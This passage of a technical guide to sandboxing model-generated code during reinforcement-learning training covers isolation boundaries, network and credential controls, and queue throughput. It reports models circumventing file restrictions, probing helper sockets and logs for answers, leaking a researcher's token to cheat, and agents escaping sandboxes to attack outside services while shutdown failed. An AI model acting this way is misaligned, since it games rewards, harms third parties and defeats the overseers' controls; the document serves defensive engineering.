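The trainer also needs its own time limit, in case the service never replies. This limit must be longer than the longest acceptable queue wait plus the execution limit. If it is shorter, the trainer gives up before the service can report which limit was exceeded. If the trainer then resubmits the program, the original may still be in the queue. 0xWJ recommends setting a long client timeout for large batches, and retrying with fewer simultaneous requests after a `queue_timeout`. Retrying a stateless run is safe because each attempt starts fresh, unlike a command repeated in one of Sandman's sandboxes.

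Counting queue time as execution time can also mislead the policy model during a rollout. Shang and colleagues say a timeout reply often means the code is too complex or contains an infinite loop. If the model gets this reply because the queue was full, it may spend the next turn optimizing a program that had nothing wrong with it. Their average latency of 0.3 seconds per call includes both scheduling and execution, so it doesn't show how long calls waited.

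Even a `worker_timeout` can be partly caused by the service. After a worker starts a program, the program may still have to wait for a processor core if the machine is running more programs than it has cores. RLinf advises setting the number of workers according to each machine's CPU count. Without such a limit, programs that would have waited in the service's queue, where the service can measure the delay, wait in the kernel's scheduler instead, and the delay counts as running time. The service then reports these programs as slow, and a trainer that scores them as failures penalizes the model for delays caused by the overloaded machine.

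## Choosing how strongly to isolate each run

Time and memory limits control how much a program can use, but the damage it can do depends mainly on which kernel handles its system calls. A bug in that kernel can affect everything else running on it. Ordinary containers on a machine share one kernel, so a bug can affect all of them, while a virtual machine has its own kernel, which may be running only the one task.

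Execution services choose between five main boundaries: a restricted process, a container, gVisor, a microVM and a full virtual machine.

### Restricted processes and containers

A restricted process is an ordinary Linux process with most of its rights removed. Teaching slides from UT Austin build one from four mechanisms:

- Namespaces give the process its own view of process numbers, files and the network.
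- A cgroup caps its memory, processor time and number of processes.
- A seccomp filter lists the system calls it may make.
- Mounts give it read-only access to the submitted program, plus a scratch directory for writing.

A run can access only what this recipe grants, so any directory or socket someone adds later could also give it a way to escape.

*Sandlock* (2026) presents a tool of this kind for code written by AI agents. It works without administrator rights and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. The paper argues that containers and microVMs, designed for long-running services, can be excessive for a Python call that takes 50 milliseconds.

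A container also relies on namespaces and cgroups, and adds an image with its own software. As with a restricted process, its weakness is that permitted system calls run in the host's kernel. According to the shayon.dev blog post *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, Docker's default seccomp profile blocks 40 to 50 system calls and allows about 300. Code inside the container could exploit a bug in any of those 300. It can also do damage by accident. *Secure Container*, a page in the documentation for the Linux distribution openEuler, warns that a container that unintentionally disturbs the kernel affects all the others on its host. The `grep` command that crashed a kernel at DeepSeek was this kind of accident.

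SandboxFusion runs submitted programs as processes inside a container, and its two isolation modes, `none` and `lite`, determine how restricted those processes are. With `none`, each program is an ordinary process in the service's own container, so it can leave behind files and background processes that are still there during later runs, and it may interfere with the service itself. With `lite`, each run gets a temporary layer over the file system, its own process numbers and network, and a cgroup. According to *FullStack Bench*, this kind of isolation lets programs write files without affecting the host and lets several programs use the same port at once. A separate network for each run would prevent the "Address already in use" error that a leftover web server causes.

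The `lite` mode needs administrator rights inside the container to create its namespaces, and the easy way to provide them is Docker's privileged mode. The shayon.dev post notes that developers who nest process namespaces inside a container often end up using it. Privileged mode gives the container every kernel privilege, removes the seccomp filter and exposes the host's devices. `lite` protects the runs from each other much better than `none`, but using it in privileged mode can leave the host more exposed. The remedy is to run the whole service in its own virtual machine. Red Hat's *About OpenShift sandboxed containers* recommends dedicated virtual machines for containers that need special privileges.

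### gVisor

gVisor handles system calls in an ordinary process called the Sentry, which is in effect a second kernel. The Sentry has its own code for each call it supports and makes only a limited set of calls to the host.

The Sentry is also tightly restricted. According to gVisor's security documentation, the Sentry's seccomp filter generally blocks it from calling `exec`, which starts a program, or `connect`, which opens a network connection. Code in the sandbox can still do both because the Sentry implements these calls internally. A helper process called the Gofer, which has slightly more privileges, handles requests that the Sentry can't serve under these restrictions.

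To reach the host, an attacker would need to exploit a bug in the Sentry and then another in the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can still call. The Sentry also stops many accidents before they reach the host. For example, it supplies its own version of `/proc`, so DeepSeek's `grep` would probably not have found the host's `kpagecgroup` file. If the Sentry itself crashes, only one sandbox ends.

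Google's *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard* explains how to train with gVisor sandboxes. It advises against standard containers because they share a kernel, so a single escape could compromise the machine. In the guide's setup, the code also runs as an ordinary user without kernel privileges. The example trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one Django issue, so it is a useful template but doesn't show how gVisor behaves across thousands of different repositories.

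### MicroVMs and full virtual machines

In a virtual machine, system calls go to the guest's own kernel. A program that crashes or takes over that kernel is still confined to its sandbox, as Alibaba Cloud's *Sandboxed containers overview* points out. To escape, the program would have to exploit a bug in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, or in the virtual disks and network cards that the hypervisor provides.

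Firecracker keeps this target small by offering very few such devices. It also runs each microVM under seccomp, cgroups and namespaces, according to *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024), so code that broke out of the virtual machine would still be in a restricted process. The paper's attacks exploit the processor that sandboxes on one machine share, whatever kernel boundary separates them. Changes in the processor's frequency can reveal what a neighbouring sandbox is running. This matters for a cloud provider with rival customers, but very little for a laboratory that runs only its own rollouts.

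Kata Containers applies the same idea to Kubernetes, which many laboratories use to place containers on a cluster's machines. Each group of containers gets a small virtual machine that the rest of the software treats like an ordinary container.

A full virtual machine imitates a more complete computer than a microVM does, usually with the program QEMU, and can run Android or a graphical desktop. It uses more resources but adds little isolation. In Huang and colleagues' ratings of DeepSeek's sandboxes, both share the top level for isolation and differ in how much of an operating system they offer and how many resources they use.

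Start-up time depends on the surrounding platform as well as the isolation boundary. Alibaba Cloud's *benefits of sandboxed container* gives about 150 milliseconds for the company's own virtual-machine sandbox and about 500 for Kata, though these are the vendor's own figures. When Yan and colleagues created sandboxes one at a time, three container systems took between 1.45 and 2.46 seconds, while Tencent's CubeSandbox restored a microVM from a snapshot (a saved copy of a running machine) in 0.08 seconds. The microVM was smaller, and the containers had to go through Kubernetes' scheduling and network set-up, so the difference can't be attributed to the boundary alone. The result does show that a microVM can start quickly. DeepSeek's microVMs, however, start more slowly than its containers.

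| Boundary | Shares the host's kernel | Start-up | Extra memory | Ordinary Linux software | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Yes | Milliseconds | Almost none | Runs, unless the filter blocks a call it needs | Short programs with tests |
| Container | Yes | About 1.5 to 2.5 s through Kubernetes | Low | Runs, but Docker inside needs extra privileges | Software engineering, general tool use |
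| gVisor | Only through a restricted set of calls | Under 0.2 s if prewarmed | One Sentry per sandbox | Mostly runs, with gaps and subtle differences | Untrusted code with simple system needs |
| MicroVM | No | About 0.1 to 0.5 s for the machine itself | A guest kernel and duplicate file caches | Runs, including Docker | Security tasks, tasks with several containers |
| Full virtual machine | No | Usually the slowest | Highest | Runs, as do other operating systems | Android, graphics |

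### DeepSeek's four backends

DeepSeek offers its four kinds of sandbox, or backends, through one Python library. The researcher who starts a job has to choose the right backend.

The reusable containers for short stateless work form a backend called FnCall, which handles contest problems, compilation, utility scripts and GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor). After each run, FnCall tries to remove whatever the program left behind. Huang and colleagues describe this clean-up as "best-effort" and give FnCall their lowest rating for isolation. If one attempt at a problem wrote its results to a temporary file and the clean-up missed it, a later attempt could read them. Reusing containers means that a run doesn't have to wait for a new one to start. At 2 seconds per new container, a step with the 24,576 runs calculated earlier would need more than 13 hours of start-up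 time in total, spread over the available machines.

Software-engineering tasks need a particular repository's software installed. Individual containers provide this, and many fit on one machine. The microVMs run on Firecracker and serve security tasks and computer-use tasks, in which the model operates graphical programs. In one week of early 2026, DeepSeek's platform served 53,590 task-specific workspaces on microVMs and 102,171 on containers.

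DeepSeek runs its containers, including FnCall's, inside QEMU virtual machines. These protect the physical machine from an escape or a kernel crash, but either one can still affect every container in the same virtual machine. In one experiment, DeepSeek started 8,192 containers on ten nodes. If each node's containers ran in a single virtual machine, one kernel crash could have ended about 800 rollouts. DeepSeek also isolates users from each other to limit how far such a fault spreads, accepting that fewer sandboxes then fit on a node.

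A task's label isn't always enough to choose the backend. In the security exercise described earlier, the target was a separate virtual machine, but the model crashed the kernel under its own container. The strong boundary around the target didn't isolate the environment the model attacked from.

### Isolation against compatibility

A container can run almost any Linux program because it uses the real Linux kernel. Its isolation is weak because the code inside can call hundreds of complicated functions in that kernel. gVisor reduces this exposure by reimplementing those functions, but Linux programs depend on details of the original, including undocumented ones, so any missing function or slight difference can make a correct program fail. *Sandlock* singles out build tools as having such subtle dependencies.

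According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection at first isolated every sandbox with gVisor when training its model Beam. As the tasks became more sophisticated, a growing share of them, including some high-priority external benchmarks, hit compatibility limits and "subtle behavioral bugs". Some of the affected tasks used Docker Compose, which starts several containers together, for example one for the model's commands and another for a database that the model may query but shouldn't modify. Reflection moved the affected tasks to Kata Containers and kept the others on gVisor. The move needed few other changes because Kata fits into Kubernetes in nearly the same way as gVisor, and Reflection's network filter is a separate component that works with both.

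Such an incompatibility can distort training without any obvious failure of the service. If a repository's tests can't pass under gVisor, every attempt at the task fails and the model learns nothing from it. A partial incompatibility is worse because it can teach the model to avoid a valid method. This happens when one correct solution fails because it uses a system call that gVisor handles differently, while another avoids the call and passes. Running each task's reference solution under the chosen boundary detects complete incompatibilities but can miss partial ones.

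MicroVMs largely avoid this trade-off because they give each program its own real Linux kernel. They are particularly useful for running Docker, which needs privileges to create mounts and configure networks. Ordinary containers usually grant these privileges through privileged mode, with the dangers described above. In a microVM, the privileges apply only to the guest's kernel.

The people who run the service have to handle some incompatibilities instead. Firecracker lacks virtio-fs, which shares the host's directories with a guest, so DeepSeek has to supply files as virtual disks. DeepSeek's layered file system also didn't work as Docker's data directory inside a microVM, so the team had to add a separate disk for that directory. These problems are easier to deal with than subtle differences in system calls, because engineers can solve them once for all tasks.

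### MicroVMs on rented machines

A hypervisor relies on special processor features, which it can use directly on a physical server. A rented cloud machine is usually already a virtual machine, so it can run a microVM only if the provider allows nested virtualization, in which one virtual machine runs inside another. Nested virtualization tends to be slower because an event that would normally involve one hypervisor may involve two.

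Some services avoid nesting. Alibaba Cloud's *Compare runC and Sandboxed-Container (runV)* lists ordinary containers as available on both virtual and bare-metal machines (whole physical servers without a provider's virtual machine in between), but virtual-machine sandboxes only on bare metal. DeepSeek's team also ran its microVM experiments on bare metal to rule out nesting, but kept its containers inside QEMU. Containers can run inside a virtual machine because they don't need the processor's virtualization features. When DeepSeek's own servers are nearly full, it sends some container tasks to rented cloud machines. It chooses tasks whose image files are already in the cloud, but containers can also run on almost any machine it could rent.

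This limitation is one reason Amazon runs Sandman on ordinary containers. Code from the policy model runs as root, the Linux administrator account, on a kernel shared with other containers on the machine, including some from other workloads. The containers aren't privileged, but they have no seccomp profile and no separate user namespace (which would make root inside the container an ordinary user outside it), and their main file system is writable. Yan and colleagues explicitly claim no protection against a malicious co-tenant, a workload that tries to attack others on the same machine.

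The Sandman team argues against Firecracker and Kata because either would require bare metal or nested virtualization. It argues against gVisor because gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that Sandman uses to block outbound access, and because the team hasn't measured gVisor's overhead. The CubeSandbox test used nested virtualization on Amazon's cloud, so it is possible there, but adopting it would have meant changing the machines or their configuration.

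The campaigns at Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, so shared-kernel containers work for ordinary software tasks. The number is poor evidence that they are secure, because most code from a model trying to fix a bug doesn't attack the kernel, and the team's security checks covered only its own sandboxes. The missing seccomp profile is harder to justify than the choice of containers, because a default profile needs no special hardware and blocks system calls that few repositories use.

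*InfiX-V1* (2026) describes the opposite choice. InfiX AI and its partners ran every task in its own microVM with E2B, an open-source sandbox system, to keep a fault in one rollout from affecting the host or other rollouts. They cite untrusted code, complicated tool calls and changes to the environment's state as reasons. Using microVMs for everything also prevents anyone from assigning a dangerous task to a weak sandbox by mistake. But the project created only a little over 100,000 sandboxes during all its training and evaluation, while one unit of DeepSeek's platform creates about 3 million a day. InfiX could accept a memory overhead per sandbox that would add up to much more at DeepSeek's scale.

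Larger laboratories have adopted microVMs too. Yan and colleagues note that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot used Kubernetes for its model Kimi K2 and Firecracker microVMs for the later Kimi K3.

### Which boundary to use

A sensible default follows from what the task needs and what it might break:

- For short stateless programs, use restricted processes or reused containers, inside a virtual machine that holds no credentials and is easy to replace.
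- For ordinary repository tasks, use one container per task, again inside virtual machines that run nothing else, with a seccomp filter. gVisor is a good alternative for tasks whose reference solutions pass under it.
- For security exercises and tasks that need Docker or kernel privileges, use a microVM for each task.
- For other operating systems and demanding graphics, use a full virtual machine.

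A more capable model justifies a stronger boundary for the same task. A weak model is unlikely to attack the kernel while solving contest problems, but a model that can find and exploit kernel bugs could do so from any sandbox that shares the host's kernel. Since training is meant to make the model more capable, the boundary should be strong enough for the model the laboratory expects at the end of the run.

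After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files, a model tried to get around the restriction with an obscure kernel request that swaps the contents of two files. The request corrupted the file system's metadata, and the file system shut down. The model was looking for answers and apparently wasn't trying to damage anything, but it was skilled enough with Linux to do serious damage.

The rest of the evidence is mostly what large teams chose and the accidents they reported. DeepSeek's published experiments measure image loading, memory and processor scheduling, but don't compare how well the backends resist attack. Reflection doesn't say how many tasks failed under gVisor.

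A rough calculation still helps to separate the cases where a shared kernel is acceptable. Suppose that 800 containers share one kernel and that each has an independent probability *p* of crashing it during its task. The probability that all 800 lose their work is

1 − (1 − *p*)^800

This is about 0.08% if *p* is one in a million, which is a minor nuisance for a training run, but about 55% if *p* is one in a thousand. For ordinary repository tasks, *p* is probably much closer to the lower value, while exercises in attacking kernels could easily reach the higher one. With a microVM for each task, a guest-kernel crash would normally lose only one rollout in either case. A laboratory can estimate *p* by counting kernel crashes for each type of task, and move a type to microVMs when its count starts to rise.

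## Restricting network access, files and credentials

A microVM keeps a program away from the host's kernel, but the program can still use every connection and password it finds inside. If a laboratory gives each microVM ordinary internet access and leaves a cloud-storage key in an environment variable so that the sandbox can upload its logs, a program could read the key and copy the laboratory's files to an outside server. It would not need to exploit a bug, because the configuration allows every request involved.

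A sandbox therefore also needs limits on the network, files and credentials that code inside it can reach. Most of these limits are standard, inexpensive security practices. The published failures came largely from gaps in controls that a laboratory thought it had.

### Separate networks for training and sandboxes

The broadest control is to give sandboxes no network route to the training hosts, which contain the model weights. DeepSeek does this with the single gateway mentioned earlier. Huang and colleagues explain that the GPU servers run trusted code, while the sandboxes run whatever the model writes and may have access to outside networks. With two separate networks, a sandbox can download a package from the internet but cannot open a connection to a training host.

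Commands, streamed output and requests to create a sandbox all pass through the gateway. Before the platform creates or deletes a sandbox, an identity service checks who is asking and whether they have permission. Users, including AI agents, can set up sub-projects and let others manage them, but they can't grant permissions they don't have or quotas larger than their own.

The gateway can be the only permitted path and still run on several machines. It stores nothing about individual sandboxes, and each sandbox's identifier shows which machine the sandbox runs on, so any copy of the gateway can forward any request. DeepSeek can add copies as traffic grows.

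Amazon's Sandman has no such separation. It runs on the training cluster's CPU machines, and the trainer's workers connect directly to each sandbox's network address. Yan and colleagues trust the trainer, the graders and the software that controls the cluster, but not the generated code or the cluster's other workloads. All of these share a network, so protection depends on rules that Sandman must install on every sandbox.

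### Denying outbound access by default

Nobody can list every address that a sandbox shouldn't contact, but denying all connections by default blocks even the ones nobody thought of.

Sandman's network rules block all outgoing traffic from a sandbox, with two exceptions. Programs inside the sandbox can connect to each other, because a test may start a web server and then send it requests. The sandbox can also reply on connections that the trainer has opened, so that the trainer can receive the results of its commands. The rules fail closed, so a fault should leave a sandbox with no network access rather than too much.

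Sandman can be this strict because the program that calls the policy model runs outside the sandbox and sends only commands into it. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training framework from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong that runs complete coding agents, such as Claude Code, inside the sandbox. The agent has to call the policy model for each next action, so the sandbox needs at least one outgoing connection.

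Generated code often runs as root, and on an ordinary Linux machine root can delete firewall rules. Sandman and LEGO-RL both prevent this with companion containers. In Kubernetes, a pod is a group of containers that share a network but can have different privileges. Sandman first starts two short-lived containers that install the firewall rules and exit. They have `NET_ADMIN`, the Linux privilege for changing network settings. The container that runs the model's code lacks this privilege, so it can't change the rules even as root. In guarded pods, Sandman also blocks raw sockets, which let a program build its own network packets.

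LEGO-RL instead uses a privileged sidecar, a companion container that runs next to the agent's for the whole rollout. The sidecar controls the network restrictions, and the agent can't modify it. A sidecar could change the rules partway through a task, which Sandman's set-up containers can't do because they have already exited. The disadvantage is that a privileged process keeps running beside untrusted code.

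These designs only help if the rules are in place. In a live check at Amazon, Yan and colleagues tested six pods labeled as having no outbound access, and all six reached the internet. A Kubernetes label is only a tag and doesn't block traffic. The rules came from a patched version of the software that creates sandboxes. Without the patch, a pod got the label but no protection, so anyone who checked the cluster's records would have thought it was safe.

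Sandman now rejects the label unless it also installs the rules. Before grading, a probe tests outbound access from inside the sandbox and compares the result with the declared setting. This is much better evidence than a configuration file, although it covers only the destinations the probe tries. The test uses few enough resources to run in every sandbox.

### Allowlists for each task

Some tasks need a few outside services. DeepSeek's training software therefore specifies network rules for each task. In the example that Huang and colleagues print, the task comes from Sphinx, a documentation tool written in Python, and the request contains this line:

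```python
network_rules={"npm": False, "pypi": True}
```

The sandbox can install packages from PyPI, the main index of Python packages, but can't reach npm, the JavaScript equivalent. The management software on the sandbox's machine enforces the list of allowed connections with a filter that uses eBPF, a way of running small programs inside the Linux kernel. The filter checks the address, port and protocol of the sandbox's traffic and rejects anything not on the list. Each sandbox has its own filter, and DeepSeek can change the rules while a task is running. For example, a task could have access to PyPI while it installs its dependencies and lose that access before the model starts work.

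Researchers write network rules for domains and mirrors (a laboratory's own copies of public package indexes), but the filter matches IP addresses. A rule can therefore cover more sites than intended, since large hosting companies often serve many unrelated sites from one address. A mirror with its own address avoids this problem.

An allowed service may also let a model do more than the task's author intended. Models at DeepSeek used package services to look for existing solutions, for instance by installing newer releases. A service that accepts uploads is riskier because a model can also use it to send data out. Read-only mirrors are therefore the best entries for an allowlist, and general-purpose sites such as GitHub are poor ones.

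### Credentials and the metadata service

Credentials are safest when they never enter the sandbox. By default, Kubernetes gives every pod a service-account token, which works as a password for the cluster's control software, but Sandman's pods have none. They don't need storage keys for their results either, because the trainer extracts the patch and runs the grading.

Sandman's own account also has limited rights. It can create and delete pods in its part of the cluster, but it can't create network policies, Kubernetes' built-in way to restrict traffic. This may be one reason Sandman installs its rules inside each pod.

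A model can leak a credential without anyone attacking the laboratory. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model publicly posted a researcher's GitHub token in an attempt to cheat at proving a theorem. If a task requires a token, the token should expire quickly and give access to only one repository.

An image can also contain secrets left over from building it. The people or agents who build a task's environment may need passwords to download its software, and these can remain in a configuration file or the command history. DeepSeek uses separate accounts for building and running environments, and removes leftover data before packing an image. DeepSeek says it does this to keep reference answers out of the image, but the clean-up can also remove forgotten passwords.

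On a cloud machine, code may be able to obtain credentials even if there are none in the sandbox. Amazon and other providers run a metadata service at an internal address, where programs can request information about the machine they run on. This information often includes temporary keys with the machine's own cloud permissions. A rule that blocks only the public internet leaves the service reachable because its address is internal.

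Sandman's outbound rules block all destinations, including the metadata service, but a pod without those rules can still reach it. Yan and colleagues attribute this to a setting that lets the service's replies travel two network hops. With a limit of one, a reply normally reaches the machine but not a container with its own network. Lowering the limit to one could therefore serve as a second barrier if no other container on the machine needs the service.

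### Tokens on inbound calls

Outbound rules don't stop anyone from connecting to the sandbox. Sandman's daemon runs the commands it receives, and in earlier deployments it accepted them from anyone who could connect. In another live check, Yan and colleagues used an unrelated pod to run commands in sandboxes that had only outbound protection. Another workload with this access to a grading sandbox could have changed its files and therefore the reward. There are no request logs, so the team can't rule out that this happened.

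The daemon now requires a token on every call except health checks, and each sandbox has a different token. Generated code runs as root alongside the daemon and might find its sandbox's token, but it would gain little, since it can already run commands there and the token wouldn't work on any other sandbox. A separate network rule allows connections to the daemon only from the trainer's pods and the machine itself, so an outsider would need both a permitted address and the right token.

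Amazon added these protections late. The four production campaigns that created 3.1 million sandboxes ran without the tokens or the inbound rule, and only two of them had outbound rules on every sandbox. All three protections are now defaults for software-engineering tasks.

The network rules make sandboxes slower to start. When the team created sandboxes one at a time, the median creation time was 2.2 seconds without the outbound and inbound guards and 3.7 seconds with both. The median container at DeepSeek lasts 17.4 minutes, and an extra 1.5 seconds would be about 0.14% of that. The delay would matter much more for short stateless programs, but a service that reuses its containers installs the rules only once per container.

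### File and socket permissions that apply to root

The execution service usually runs some software of its own inside the sandbox. At DeepSeek, a helper program there receives the trainer's commands through a Unix-domain socket (a connection point for programs on the same machine, usually visible as a file) and logs their output. Code that can write to the socket could send commands as if they came from the trainer, and code that can read the logs might find information left over from earlier steps. Models at DeepSeek tried both while looking for answers.

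Ordinary file permissions don't prevent this because root can bypass them, and many tasks need root, for instance to install system packages. DeepSeek's example starts its sandbox as root.

DeepSeek uses AppArmor, a part of the Linux kernel that restricts selected programs. An AppArmor profile lists the files and sockets a program may use, and the kernel checks it separately from ordinary permissions. Huang and colleagues apply these profiles to every process the model controls, including those running as root. The model can still install software and edit the repository, but it cannot access the helper's logs or socket.

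These rules cover only the operations their writers anticipated. The unusual kernel request that shut down a file system at DeepSeek, described earlier, was an attempt to get around such rules. Huang and colleagues say their access controls are not a general defence against destructive behaviour such as triggering a kernel bug.

Mounting files read-only is a simpler protection. Sandman does this with its daemon, and LEGO-RL does it with the agent's software and the grading tools. This protects only the mounted files. Sandman's daemon relies on the image's copy of `bash`, the standard Linux shell, and the main file system is writable, so a program running as root might replace the shell. Models at DeepSeek tried to replace it. Sandman grades in a separate sandbox, so a shell replaced in the model's sandbox would not be there during the tests.

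### Models that reached outside systems

Several laboratories have reported that models in training or testing reached systems outside their sandboxes. *Let It Flow*, a paper by researchers at Alibaba, describes one such case from training. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On September 20, an OpenAI model reached a public chatbot from a training run that should have had no access to the live internet.

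Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI discovered the July attack on Hugging Face on July 20. Thousands of agents had left the sandbox, and hundreds took part in the attack. The company paused some of its training for two weeks from late July and announced stronger controls on August 18. The September case came about a month later.

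In September, detection was fast but the response was slow. TechSpot gives the times:

- The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes.
- A person acknowledged it 3 minutes later.
- The automatic shutdown failed.
- The run continued for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand.

The model therefore kept running for up to 2 hours and 48 minutes. According to the company's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but the failed shutdown made the early warning much less useful. A laboratory should test its shutdown in the same way as its network rules, by triggering it on a real run and checking that everything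 stops.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that work restarted on October 1, after 11 days. TechSpot adds that the company will not resume training the model involved and plans a new run. Together, the two pauses lasted about 25 days, though neither stopped all of OpenAI's training. The 1.5 seconds per sandbox is a small delay by comparison.

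These cases involved some of the most capable models, so a university group can't infer much from them about a small model that solves contest problems. But a small model's code can still leak a key by accident, and blocking its network access has almost no downside because contest programs rarely need a network.

### OpenAI's defensive design

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new requirements.

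Programs that execute generated code now need stronger isolation, and so does any software that a model's output could compromise. This includes even graders that only read a model's answer, because a bug in the code that parses the answer could give the model control of the grader.

OpenAI also designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service isn't enough to gain access to the internet or other internal networks. It removed vulnerable shared services, reduced permanent privileges, and began continuously testing the boundaries with its own models. The strictest rules apply to cybersecurity work and to Astra, a model line that may have critical hacking abilities.

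A separate monitoring layer uses small detectors to examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. The detectors pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute and look at the model's tool calls, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams to likely violations of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. If that rule applied to the September run, someone should have stopped it about two hours earlier.

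This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, although the figure varies widely. A cluster that uses 100 GPUs to generate rollouts would need the equivalent of about 20 more. Network rules use far less computing power and can also provide a simple alarm. If a sandbox has no legitimate reason to open an outside connection, the service can log every attempt.

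In October, OpenAI moved all training of its most advanced models off the live web, and the models now search and browse a stored copy. Constantin reports that the restriction will remain until better safeguards exist. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes combining this offline environment with several layers of isolation. These layers are essential because a stored copy removes the need for a live connection but doesn't block one. According to IANS, the September run already used a stored copy, and the model still reached the internet.

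Using a stored copy of web pages also helps training, because differences in reward then depend more on what the model did. Sixteen rollouts of the same task may run at different times, and a live page can change or disappear between them. However, the copy goes out of date and can't reproduce every interactive site.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, and aviation and nuclear power already use them. A written case is useful for an execution service because people have to state assumptions that they can then test. For example, a test of the assumption "this sandbox has no internet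 access" would have failed immediately on Amazon's six pods.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, treats sandboxes as the main safeguard during research, while alignment tests and close monitoring become more important once staff start using a model. A model still in training may not have had all its safety training, so the sandbox has to work even if the model behaves badly.

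### Tasks that need the network

Cutting off the network makes some tasks impossible and the results of others misleading. A correct solution can fail because the repository's tests need to download a data file or contact a public server. The Sandman team checked 500 reference solutions, and 11 received a different verdict when the sandbox had no outbound access.

The usual remedy is to copy the needed files into the sandbox beforehand. Du and colleagues pack each task's test dependencies into its image, so the result no longer depends on an outside server. This makes images larger and requires rebuilding them when a dependency changes. Mirrors are more flexible, but if one breaks down, many rollouts can fail at once. DeepSeek runs several copies of such services behind one network address, and the network redirects traffic within seconds if a copy stops responding.

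Tasks that teach a model to use websites are harder to move offline, because the sites have to respond to the model. The laboratory must either build working imitations or allow some live access. Constantin reports that OpenAI can't yet isolate its training completely, because tests still need some outside connections to run and to let staff watch them. Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on October 9, so those evaluations can't include tests that depend on a live site.

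For ordinary programming tasks, it is usually easier to drop the few that can't run offline. Even if all 11 affected tasks in Amazon's check proved impossible to repair, removing them would shrink the set by only 2.2%.

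## Serving tens of thousands of short runs per training step

Short stateless programs are the easiest runs to isolate because they rarely need a network, a password or an installed repository, but their number makes them difficult to serve. Microsoft's mathematics model rStar2-Agent made up to 45,000 tool calls per training step, and each call paused its rollout until the result came back.

At this volume, most of the design work concerns queues. Designers have to choose how many programs run at once, how programs reach the machines, and what happens when more arrive than the machines can run.

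### Microsoft's service for rStar2-Agent

One machine in the 64-GPU training cluster, the master node, has a central queue and 32 processes that Shang and colleagues call send workers ("senders" below). The other machines are worker nodes, and each runs a small scheduler and 1,024 workers. A tool call takes the following route:

1. The policy model writes a tool call, and the trainer extracts the program and adds it to the central queue.
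2. A free sender takes up to 64 calls from the queue. It sends them to a worker node as one batch when it has 64, or after a fixed wait if fewer have arrived.
3. The scheduler on the worker node gives each call to an idle worker.
4. The workers run the programs and return the results to the sender.
5. The sender forwards the results to the rollouts, which continue. It doesn't send another batch until it has the results of this one.

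Batching reduces the number of messages between machines. For example, 45,000 calls need only 704 messages when sent in batches of 64. A batch is sent after a fixed wait even if it isn't full, so a lone call isn't held until 63 others arrive, but the wait adds a short delay when there are few calls.

Shang and colleagues measured an average of 0.3 seconds from sending a call to receiving its result. One sentence of their paper gives the throughput as "45 calls per step", evidently a typo for 45,000.

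### How many calls it can handle

Each of the 32 senders can have one batch of 64 calls out at a time, so the workers never have more than 32 × 64 = 2,048 calls between them. If each batch comes back after 0.3 seconds, the service handles

2,048 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 6,800 calls per second

and gets through 45,000 calls in about 6.6 seconds. This is an estimate of the maximum, and the actual training run probably never came close to it for long.

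The 45,000 calls can't all have arrived at once, although the paper describes them as "concurrent". If they had, the average call would have spent more than 3 seconds in the queue, but the measured average for the whole call was 0.3 seconds. The run took a week for 510 steps, or about 20 minutes per step, so a step with 45,000 calls averages 38 calls per second. At 0.3 seconds each, about 11 calls would be in progress at a time on average.

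The 0.3 seconds therefore reflects a fairly light load, and most of the capacity is for bursts. Microsoft generates 16,384 rollouts per step, and those that start together may make their first calls at about the same time. If all 16,384 made a call in the same second, the queue would clear in about 2.4 seconds.

With the usual eight GPUs per machine, the cluster would have seven worker nodes and 7,168 workers, three and a half times as many as the senders can keep busy, so the number of workers does not limit the estimate. The processor cores might be a tighter limit. If an average call needs 0.1 seconds of computation, 6,800 calls per second would occupy 680 cores. On a cluster with fewer free cores, the programs would slow each other down and the average call would take longer than 0.3 seconds.

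### When one call in a batch is slow

The estimate also assumes that every call takes the same time, but a few programs loop until the worker kills them at the time limit, apparently 4 seconds in RLinf's set-up.

Here is a simplified model. Suppose that 99% of calls take 0.3 seconds, 1% run to a 4-second limit, slow calls occur independently, and every batch is full. A sender can't send its next batch until the slowest call in the current one has finished. The probability that a batch of 64 contains at least one slow call is

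1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 47%

so the average batch takes

0.47 × 4 + 0.53 × 0.3 ≈ 2.06 seconds

The service now handles only about 1,000 calls per second, and 45,000 calls take about 45 seconds instead of 6.6.

Very little of this delay comes from the slow programs themselves. When 1% of calls take 4 seconds, the average call takes 0.34 seconds instead of 0.3. If each call freed its place as soon as it finished, the same load would take 7.4 seconds. The other 38 seconds come from places that stay reserved for finished calls because another call in the same batch is still running.

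Smaller batches help, provided that there are more senders to keep the same number of calls in progress:

| Calls per batch | Senders | Batches with a slow call | Time for 45,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
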